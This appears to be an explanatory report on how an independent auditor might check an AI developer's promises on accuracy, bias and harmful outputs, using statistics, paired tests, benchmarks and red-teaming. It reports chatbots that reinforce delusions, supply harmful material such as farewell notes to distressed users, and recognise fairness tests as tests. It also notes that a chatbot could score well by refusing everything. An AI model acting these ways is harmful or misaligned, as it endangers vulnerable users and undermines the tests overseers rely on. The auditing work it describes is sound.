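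The people checking the answers should not know which ones the grader flagged. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of software that recommends products and films, showed human labellers the grader's verdict and acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it. Larkfield's auditor could mix the 120 flagged answers with 120 unflagged ones.

Too little checking can make the corrected results unusable. In the same study, the researchers had only three examples from which to estimate one of the grader's rates on a set of films, and three of the four corrected results were below zero, which is impossible. A poor grader also makes the errors larger. If it catches only 60% of wrong answers and passes only 60% of right ones, the correction divides by 0.2, which makes every sampling error five times as large.

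Reusing the grader's rates on a new model is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this assumes the grader behaves the same way with both models. If Larkfield's new chatbot makes subtler mistakes than the old one, the grader may catch 70% of them instead of 90%, and the corrected error rate will be too low. Clinicians should mark a new sample whenever the model changes substantially.

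### Who decides what is true?

Reference answers work well for voting deadlines and doses of common medicines, but badly for questions such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which was in the news study. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 40% of the answers to that question, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Some of the answers about Orbán were no doubt bad, but journalists may also disagree about what a good answer is.

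Combining factual errors with judgements about bias or sources can greatly change an audit's result. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers. Nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Someone who hears only the 90% figure will probably assume it is the rate of factual errors.

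A set of questions can be one-sided even if the answers are graded fairly. *Innovating for the Public Good* included questions based on attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races. A tester would need matching questions about Republicans to find out whether chatbots treat both parties alike.

Critics could reasonably worry that accuracy audits will become a way to control opinion. If a company must pass an audit to stay in business, whoever writes the reference answers has a say in what millions of people read. China's standard, which counts harm to the national image among the risks in a model's output, shows that a government can use technical tests this way.

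But without audits, the developer makes these choices alone. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue that monitoring would let the public understand, and have a say in, how AI affects politics. Older sources were not neutral either, a point that Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion, makes about search engines in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The worry about control is a good reason to keep opinions out of the pass mark and to stop governments from writing the reference answers, but not to skip checking facts such as drug doses.

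The auditor also can't treat a question as open just because some people dispute the answer. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes an earlier test in which Claude called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue". The article calls this misleading because several official reviews had upheld the result. A workable rule is to treat a factual question as settled when the best available evidence or official records give a clear answer and no comparable authority disagrees.

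Medicine has open questions too. For example, national guidelines differ on who should be screened for some cancers. Larkfield's auditor could accept an answer that follows any of the guidelines named in advance, as long as the answer mentions that the advice differs.

The clinicians will still disagree about some answers. Suppose they agree that 70 of 2,000 answers are wrong but cannot agree about another 40. The error rate is 3.5% without the disputed answers and 5.5% with them, so the verdict depends on how the auditor counts them. The auditor should report both figures and publish the disputed questions, with any personal details removed, along with each side's reasons. Larkfield should be able to challenge a reference answer before a panel of clinicians employed by neither Larkfield nor the auditor, and the auditor should publish any resulting changes.

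## Auditing bias

A developer can keep a promise about average accuracy even if its chatbot serves some people badly. Suppose 90% of the health questions Larkfield receives are in English and 10% are in Spanish. If the chatbot gives wrong answers to 4% of the English questions and 12% of the Spanish ones, its overall error rate is 4.8%. Larkfield has kept its promise of 5%, but someone who asks in Spanish is three times as likely to get a wrong answer.

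This is one of several problems that people call bias, and each needs its own measure.

| Kind of bias | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes in decisions | The tool shortlists 30% of men and 22% of women | Lower selection rate divided by the higher one |
| Unequal quality of service | Health answers are wrong more often in Spanish | Difference between the groups' error rates |
| Stereotyped content | Summaries of the same career call men "decisive" and women "caring" | Share of summaries with each kind of word, by group |
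| Political slant | The chatbot argues well for one party's health policy and badly for the other's | Share of matched requests that get equally good answers |

A good result on one measure of bias is weak evidence of good results on others. For example, Anthropic reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a test of stereotypes. Some of its questions ask which of two people did something when the text doesn't contain the answer, and the score reflects how often the model picks the person who fits a stereotype. A model could answer "not enough information" to every such question and still rank job applicants unfairly.

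### The selection ratio

Larkfield's promised selection ratio of at least 0.8 comes from an American rule of thumb. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it. An employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is relevant to the job. The guidelines also allow for exceptions, because a low ratio among a handful of applicants may be due to chance and a ratio above 0.8 can still reflect a real disadvantage.

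Suppose an employer using Larkfield's tool shortlists 60 of 200 men and 44 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 22%, so the ratio is 0.73. Auditors usually calculate the 95% confidence interval on a logarithmic scale, because ratios are lopsided (they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit):

exp[ln(0.733) ± 1.96 × √(1/44 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/200)].

The interval runs from about 0.52 to 1.03. The tool might be shortlisting women at about half the rate of men, or at a slightly higher rate than men, so the auditor can neither pass nor fail it.

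With 2,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.66 and 0.82. It excludes 1, so the auditor can say that the tool selects women at a lower rate. But it still includes 0.8, so the auditor would need about 3,000 applicants in each group to say that Larkfield has broken its promise. Even if the tool shortlisted exactly 20% of both groups, the auditor would need about 620 applicants in each for the whole interval to lie above 0.8 and show that the promise holds.

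The legal basis for the four-fifths rule is weakening. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach is inconsistent with Title VII, the employment section of the 1964 Civil Rights Act, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The federal personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its own rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against discrimination at work, plans to rescind the guidelines themselves, and the change is projected to take effect in January 2027, the National Law Review reports.

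The Civil Rights Act itself has not changed. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's disparate impact provisions still protect workers from unfair AI screening. She says the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Larkfield chose the 0.8 figure itself, so the auditor can hold it to that whatever happens to the guidelines.

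### Why one tool cannot meet every criterion

The selection ratio doesn't measure whether applicants are suitable for the job. Suppose the auditor could determine that 50 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable, but only 20 of 100 in group B. These shares are called base rates. Suppose also that the tool shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones in each group, so its error rates are the same for both groups.

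| Group | Suitable people shortlisted | Unsuitable people shortlisted | Share of the shortlist that is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 80% |
| B | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 50% |

A place on the shortlist is much weaker evidence of suitability for someone from group B than for someone from group A. Larkfield could fix this by shortlisting only 4 of group B's unsuitable applicants, which would raise the share of suitable people among those shortlisted from group B to 80%. But the tool would then shortlist 5% of unsuitable people in group B and 20% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

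Better engineering will not remove this conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, derived the relationship behind it. If p is the base rate, v is the share of the shortlist that is suitable and m is the share of suitable people the tool misses, then the share of unsuitable people it shortlists must be

p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

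If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, they must have different results. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect, a score cannot meet three conditions at once: it means the same thing in both groups, suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and unsuitable people do too.

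Larkfield would also break its promise with either version of the tool, since their selection ratios are 0.64 and 0.4. An auditor who waited for the results could therefore find one criterion that the tool passed and another that it failed, which is another reason to choose and justify the criterion beforehand.

Larkfield's promise determines the main criterion. The selection ratio is also practical because nobody has to decide who was suitable. Employers' records of suitability are often managers' ratings of past staff, and those managers may have been biased. Where better evidence exists, such as scores on a relevant skills test, the auditor should report error rates alongside the ratio.

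### Changing only the name

A low selection ratio doesn't show why the tool chose fewer women, but paired testing can isolate one possible cause. The tester submits the same application twice, changing only the name or another detail that signals the applicant's group, so any systematic difference in the results must come from that change. Economists have tested human employers this way for decades.

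*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the US. Each model answered yes or no to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. In one comparison, the two applicants differed only in having a distinctively Black or distinctively white name.

The gap comes only from pairs in which the model accepted one applicant and not the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. A large experiment on human recruiters had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, none significantly favoured white names and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini,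 one of the more recent, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

The researchers suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias, but they did not test this and had only one model from 2023. They reasonably consider bias in either direction unfair. Such gaps can also be hard to see in a selection ratio. If a tool accepts 50% of one group and 48% of another, the ratio is 0.96, but the same two-point gap between 8% and 6% gives a ratio of 0.75.

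A paired test isolates the effect of a demographic trait only if the versions being compared are otherwise identical. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate each applicant's salary. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by about 1% to 2.8%. But the male versions also contained words like "decisive", while the female versions contained words like "empathetic".

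The researchers then tested the two causes separately on 300 CVs with four of the models. The wording affected the estimate every time. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when the models played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who looked only at the original comparison would have attributed too much of the gap to the name.

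The same study measured stereotypes in the reasons the models gave for their recommendations. The models described female versions of the CVs with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, but mostly because the CVs already contained such words. Larkfield's auditor should therefore compare summaries of identically worded CVs before concluding that the model adds stereotypes.

### When models rank CVs

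Larkfield's tool ranks applicants against each other, which could produce different biases from judging them one at a time. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) compared the two approaches on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The study covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with 12 basic profiles for each field and 40 names.

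None of the 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, about two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, with a gap of 0.2 percentage points between groups. After collecting more data, the researchers could rule out a ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

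The design of the test affected the results. When four CVs were identical apart from names associated with different ethnic groups, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the CVs differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the equal rankings do not by themselves show that the models were fair. When asked what the request was for, the models described the identical-CV comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time.

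So the researchers disguised the test by varying the candidates' quality and rotating the names so that each ethnic group appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. Only 2% of the models' unprompted descriptions then mentioned a fairness test. Being listed first raised a candidate by an average of 0.11 places. This effect was at least as large as any ethnic effect in the rankings, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

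Larkfield's auditor should use the same disguise, shuffle the order of applicants, and check that the test can detect a real bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings and recovered a large one accurately, but could not distinguish the smallest ones from zero. They also caught their own mistake. A change in the prompt's wording seemed to put Black applicants 0.32 points behind, but the two groups had been assigned to different applications, and the gap almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for this.

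These results are encouraging for current models, but they do not show that any particular hiring product is unbiased. The profiles were synthetic, the prompts were short and names were the only sign of ethnicity. Keita and colleagues cite other research in which realistic context produced interview-rate gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, and in which African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. An auditor should therefore repeat the paired tests with Larkfield's actual instructions and real CVs with personal details removed.

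### Testing for political slant

Auditors can also use paired tests for political bias, but they can't keep the content the same, as they can with identical CVs. Defending one party's policy takes different facts and arguments from defending the other's, so someone has to judge whether the two answers are equally good.

Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics, for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Each pair approached a topic from opposing sides, for example by asking for a persuasive essay on each. Another model graded whether both answers had similar depth, engagement and evidence. The same model also counted refusals and checked whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

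On the main measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The ranking is less reliable than these scores suggest because Anthropic tested its own models with their standing instructions but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

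The grader in the main test was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Claude was partly grading its own answers. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But two graders can agree and both be wrong, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which GPT-5 passed a pair even though one answer, while pleasant and neutral, did not do what the user had asked.

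OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) assessed the content of each answer instead of comparing two. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each ranging from an emotional liberal question to an emotional conservative one. A model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, expressing political opinions as its own, covering only one side and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Emotional liberal questions raised the models' bias scores more than emotional conservative ones did.

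OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes responses on non-political subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses could be as much as 1% of the political ones. An auditor should ask for the rate among responses to political questions alone.

The two tests can give conflicting results for the same model. A model that wrote equally fierce essays for both parties could do well on Anthropic's main measure, but OpenAI's grader might mark both essays down if they presented the opinions as the model's own. A third approach is to ask users. Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Users can be mistaken, but a panel with equal numbers from each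 side would be a useful check on a developer's choice of grader.

US federal agencies have their own definition of bias for the language models they buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires that models not take sides politically or slant their answers to promote "ideological dogmas". It also prohibits developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

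The memo sets no pass mark and does not require an independent audit. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as a system card, and may ask for the results of the vendors' own bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. Agencies are supposed to write the requirements into contracts so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

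A ban on intentional slant is hard to check from outputs, since a model can pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it. An auditor inside the company could read the standing instructions and the guidance given to the people who rate answers. The order's title names only one political direction, so an auditor should test for slant in both.

### What companies did after a public audit

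*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three companies' software was far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, for whom no company's error rate was above 1%.

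Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*, and added two companies that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved a great deal, while the two audited for the first time were about as inaccurate as the others had been. This suggests that publicly naming companies can lead them to fix a fault, though the researchers didn't choose the companies at random, and the named ones could have tuned their software to this kind of photograph. The audit also shows the value of reporting results by group, since Amazon's error rate was 8.7% overall but 31.4% for darker-skinned women.

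### What the employer's data adds

Larkfield's auditor can run paired tests, compare error rates between languages, and check whether Larkfield tests each update for bias and warns employers about known weaknesses. But to calculate a selection ratio for real applicants, the auditor needs the employer's records of who applied, who made the shortlist and when staff overruled the tool.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues against setting a fixed outcome, such as a ratio of 0.8, for general-purpose systems, because the people setting it lack the context. It recommends disclosure and tests under different design choices instead. That makes sense for a general chatbot, but Larkfield sells its model for hiring and has promised a figure. Larkfield should therefore require employers to cooperate with audits as a condition of using the tool. The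 auditor should choose which employers take part, since those who volunteer are probably the most careful.

Lawsuits may also give developers a reason to get this data. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells AI screening software to employers, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

Employers often don't know which group an applicant belongs to, because applicants can decline to say and the law may limit what an employer can ask or keep. The GDPR treats ethnic origin and health as sensitive data. The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias in high-risk systems such as hiring tools. In the US, the EEOC (2026) proposed in July to stop requiring employers to file reports on the make-up of their workforce. Constangy's *The Big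 Ten* says the agency also plans to drop record-keeping requirements linked to the Uniform Guidelines.

If auditors guess applicants' groups from their names, wrong guesses make a biased tool look fairer. Suppose the true selection rates are 30% for men and 22% for women, the groups are the same size, and the software that guesses from names puts 20% of each group in the other. The apparent rates become 28.4% and 23.6%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's rises from 0.73 to 0.83 and the tool appears to pass.

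If the auditor knows how often the guesses are wrong, it can correct for this, as it can for an unreliable grader. Here the apparent gap is 4.8 points, and dividing it by 1 − 2 × 0.2 gives the true gap of 8 points. To measure the error rate, the auditor could ask a random sample of applicants to state their group in a survey that the employer never sees.

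## Auditing harmful outputs

Larkfield promised that its chatbot would give harmful answers to under 0.1% of a defined class of requests. This limit is 50 times stricter than the one for health answers, so small disagreements about what counts as harmful matter a lot. If two people grade 3,000 answers and disagree about 1% of them, they disagree about 30 answers, while three harmful answers are enough to put the measured rate at 0.1%.

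### Drawing the line

The auditor needs a written line between acceptable and harmful answers for each hazard. The table gives examples.

| Hazard | Acceptable | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Responds kindly, explains warning signs, gives a helpline | Encourages it or describes methods |
| Sexual content involving minors | Explains how to report abuse | Describes a child sexually, even in fiction |
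| Fraud | Explains how a common scam works | Writes a message ready to send to a victim |
| Violence | Explains the causes of a past attack | Helps plan an attack on someone |
| Weapons | Explains first aid after exposure to a nerve agent | Gives usable help with making one |
| Reinforcement of delusions | Takes the user's fear seriously without confirming the belief | Agrees that the neighbours are sending coded messages |

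Whether an output is harmful sometimes depends on who is asking. A novelist might ask for a character's suicide note, and so might someone who is thinking of suicide and calls it fiction. A rule for judging such outputs could allow the note unless the user has shown signs of being at risk, and list those signs.

The rules also have to cover harmful answers that contain no dangerous instructions, because a grader looking only for such instructions would pass them. When researchers posed as a teenager reporting a sexual assault, one chatbot replied that the teenager's actions may have attracted "unwanted attention", according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

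Before the real test, two graders should separately mark 200 answers, compare their marks and rewrite any rule that led them to disagree.

### AILuminate as a starting point

An auditor can take some categories of harmful output from existing benchmarks. One is AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), the benchmark's working group includes academics, civil society groups, and staff from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies. The industry therefore has some say in what counts as a failure.

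MLCommons divides 12 categories of hazard into three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes such as fraud, hate, defamation, privacy violations and breaches of intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical advice, which may be fine in one product and not in another.

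The first version of MLCommons' safety benchmark for large language models had more than 24,000 prompts, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Software sends the prompts to a chatbot and records its responses, and specialised models then classify each response by whether it violates a written standard. The chatbot gets an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent.

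An Excellent chatbot violates the standard in fewer than 0.1% of its responses, the same limit Larkfield promises. The other grades compare the chatbot with a reference system made from openly available models. A Very Good chatbot has fewer than half as many violations as the reference. If the reference's rate were 2%, a chatbot with a rate of 0.9% would be Very Good, even though that is nine times Larkfield's limit. Several frontier models have received Good or Very Good for ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but neither grade would confirm Larkfield's promise.

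The benchmark's prompts are deliberately clear-cut and do not come from real users, and MLCommons warns that results can differ considerably from a system's actual behaviour. Version 1.1, which added French in February 2025, still tests only one prompt and one response at a time, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* It therefore can't detect a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusion over 200 messages, one of the dangers that prompted the attorneys general's letter. MLCommons has since added a separate benchmark for jailbreaks and is developing tests for AI agents.

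Larkfield's auditor could borrow AILuminate's categories and its written standard, add a category for delusions, and take the requests from Larkfield's own logs.

### From ordinary requests to deliberate misuse

The auditor should start with ordinary requests and leave deliberate attacks until last. Larkfield's engineers will probably tighten the filters as soon as they see an attack succeed, and the auditor needs to test the chatbot people were using before that change.

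To assess ordinary use, the auditor draws the planned random sample of at least 3,000 real requests, which is the only sample that can show whether Larkfield kept its promise.

Audits should also test how models respond to vulnerable users. A question about the maximum dose of a medicine usually comes from someone who wants to take it safely, but it may signal suicidal intent if the user has just said that life is pointless. Clinicians can write profiles of users who differ in age, condition and how openly they describe their distress. They should also vary the reasons for the distress. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, responded differently depending on which risk factor the user mentioned.

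Long conversations need their own tests. The company Mpathic tested chatbots with 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns and found that many did fairly well when the risk was explicit, but almost all struggled with subtler signs. Its co-founder told Axios that the quality of advice also tends to fall as a conversation goes on (*AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 2026). Leading developers pay Mpathic for advice, so it has an interest in finding problems it can help fix, but other researchers have reported similar weaknesses.

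Real conversations are even better test material. For DelusionEval, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected 589 conversation histories from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. A tester gives a new model one of these histories and checks whether its response to the next message goes along with a delusion that an older model had already encouraged. But 18 people can't represent everyone at risk, and the new model's earlier replies might have kept the conversation from reaching that point.

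Red-teaming comes last. Testers deliberately try to misuse the model, for example by disguising the purpose of a request. According to Stanford HAI, every model tested with such attacks on AILuminate did worse than under normal conditions. Since these attempts aren't a sample of real requests, the auditor should report how much effort a failure took instead of a failure rate. For example, "Two of ten specialists obtained usable fraud material within eight hours" is more informative than "3% of attacks succeeded", because the percentage depends on how many hopeless attacks the testers tried.

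The auditor should mix harmless requests into every stage. Otherwise a chatbot could get a perfect score by refusing everything, including a parent's question about how to store medicines safely. China's standard has a similar check, but its 300 questions give only a rough estimate of how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests. If Larkfield's chatbot refused 15 of 300, its refusal rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%.

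A refusal can also be harmful. The researchers who tested OLMo warn that a chatbot that stops engaging when someone mentions suicide may make that person feel abandoned or discourage them from seeking help. The auditor should mark "I can't discuss this" as a failure when it is the whole reply to someone in distress, and report these failures separately from answers that encourage self-harm.

### What outside tests have found

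Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, ran one of the largest outside tests. It measured 14 kinds of behaviour in more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, without sharing the conversations themselves.

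Transluce found that recent models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with a task, such as writing a farewell note, when they should have noticed the user's distress. Models often suggested getting help and supplied the harmful material in the same answer. Larkfield's grading rule should count such an answer as harmful, because including a helpline number doesn't make the harmful material safe.

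In a smaller study, researchers from University College London, the UK's AI Security Institute, Microsoft AI and elsewhere combined each of five conditions, such as depression and psychosis, with each of six things a user might want from the conversation, to make 30 user profiles. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that they tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations of up to ten turns, an average of three for each pairing of profile and chatbot. They found clinically significant risk with almost every type of user, though less in newer models. The risk usually built up over several turns, which a test with single questions would miss.

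Tests with simulated teenagers have found problems too. In a study of 25 chatbots in *JAMA Network Open*, reviewers assessed the responses in 75 conversations about health crises. They rated 81% of the responses understandable but only 47% appropriate, according to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots*. Science News reports that general chatbots failed to refer users to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations and that companion chatbots did worse. The researchers did not compare the chatbots with human clinicians, so the study can't show whether a teenager would have got better answers from one.

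The effect of such tests is unclear. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told Axios after Transluce's study that they were working on improvements, but their published statements named no specific fix resulting from it. Companies also tend to reply that the tests are out of date. When Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, judged four leading chatbots unsafe for teenagers' mental health, a Meta spokesperson told Education Week (2025) that the tests came before important updates.

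Some updates seem to have worked. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models with an invented user who had delusions, 404 Media reports. They found that GPT-5.2 had "effectively reversed" the safety profile of the older GPT-4o, even in longer conversations, according to IBTimes UK. But OpenAI was facing lawsuits over users' deaths at the time, so nobody can tell how much outside testing contributed to the improvement. An auditor can still check whether an update fixed a particular problem by repeating the same conversations with the old and new versions, then trying new ones that the developer has not seen.

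### What no failures in 3,000 trials shows

Suppose the auditor grades 3,000 randomly chosen answers and finds none that are harmful. If each answer independently has a probability p of being harmful, the probability of finding none in n answers is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this probability is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. The result just about supports Larkfield's promise, but at a rate of 0.1%, a service that received 10 million such requests a day would still give 10,000 harmful answers a day. To support a limit of one in a million, or ten harmful answers a day, the auditor would need about three million trials without a failure.

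One harmful answer among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, and Larkfield would not pass. The auditor could allow for one harmful answer by planning from the start to sample about 4,750 answers. But an auditor who keeps adding answers until the result looks good will pass too many bad chatbots.

A good developer can also fail an audit because the sample is too small. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the rate Larkfield promised, the chance of finding no harmful answers in 3,000 is only about 22%. With 20,000 answers, the auditor could allow up to 12 failures and still be 95% confident that the true rate was under 0.1%. Larkfield's chance of passing would then be about 79%. Larkfield could reasonably pay for the larger sample if it wants a fairer test.

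Software would have to do much of the grading for a sample that large, and its mistakes matter more when failures are rare. If the software misses one harmful answer in five, 3,000 answers with no flags support an upper limit of 0.125% on the rate of harmful answers instead of 0.1%, and the auditor needs 3,750 unflagged answers to support the 0.1% limit. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, people will have to read about 200 false alarms in a sample of 20,000 answers.

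These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and resemble real requests. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT by posing as three 13-year-olds, and found more than half of 1,200 responses harmful. *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that each of the three had 20 predetermined prompts, so the responses came from only 60 prompts. That was enough to show a problem, but an auditor who collected 3,000 harmless answers to the same 60 prompts would learn very little about prompts that nobody tried.

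A large sample doesn't help if it leaves out the dangerous cases. Suppose 2% of requests come late in long conversations with people in crisis, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 5% of those and none of the others. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, which is higher than the developer promised. An auditor who tested only short conversations could run a million trials and find no harmful answers.

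Stamatis and Hull (2026) point out that nobody knows how closely most mental health safety tests match the way people write to chatbots. They compared the results of such tests with an audit of more than 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Stamatis works at Slingshot AI, so the audit was not independent. Larkfield's auditor could use the same method with conversations it had sampled itself.

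### Forecasting rare answers

An auditor can learn more from each request by estimating the probability of a harmful answer instead of recording whether one appeared. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used these probabilities to forecast failures that had not yet happened.

Most requests have a tiny chance of producing a harmful answer, but as testers try more requests, the highest probability they find tends to rise in a predictable way. Researchers have measured this trend in a small set of requests and extended it to a much larger one. Suppose the riskiest of 3,000 requests has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. Trying each request once would almost certainly produce no harmful answers. But by extending the trend, testers might estimate that the riskiest of three million requests has a one in five chance. If so, Larkfield should look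 for that request before users find it.

The method could forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as the researchers had tested. For a service that receives 10 million such requests a day, a forecast from 3,000 requests to three million would cover only about seven hours. The auditor also needs the model's internal probabilities or a large number of repeated answers. A forecast from ordinary requests may fail if a new group of users starts asking for something different. A worrying forecast is a good reason to investigate, but the auditor should still use the sample to decide whether Larkfield passes, even if the forecast is reassuring.

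### Do warnings reach anyone who can act?

Tests of outputs can't show what Larkfield does when something goes wrong. Suppose a mother writes to say that the chatbot encouraged her daughter to stop eating. A support worker might apologise and close the complaint, or might pass it to someone who can change the chatbot that day. The auditor should check Larkfield's internal controls in several ways:

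- Draw 100 complaints about harm at random and trace each one. If 60 reached the safety team but only five reached anyone with the power to change the product, the auditor should find out who stopped the rest and why. Since staff may have filed serious complaints under "billing" or "other", the auditor should search those too.
- Start from serious incidents in lawsuits or the news and work backwards to the first warning Larkfield received.
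- Send 20 realistic complaints from ordinary accounts, with the knowledge of one board member, and record how long each takes to reach the right person. The auditor should withdraw them afterwards so that they don't take up time needed for real users.
- Choose staff to interview from a full list that includes people who have left. The auditor asks them privately whether they raised concerns, compares their accounts with the company's records, and checks whether those who spoke up lost projects or promotions.
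- Ask for a drill. At two o'clock on a Sunday morning, can the person on duty switch off a dangerous feature without permission from the product team? Records of past launches will show whether managers have overruled the safety team, and for what reasons.

The auditor should be suspicious of a very short list of incidents. If Larkfield gets 100,000 requests a day in the relevant categories and the sample suggests that 0.05% of the answers are harmful, it gives about 50 harmful answers a day. If the company recorded only three incidents all year, users probably had no easy way to report problems, or staff weren't writing them down.

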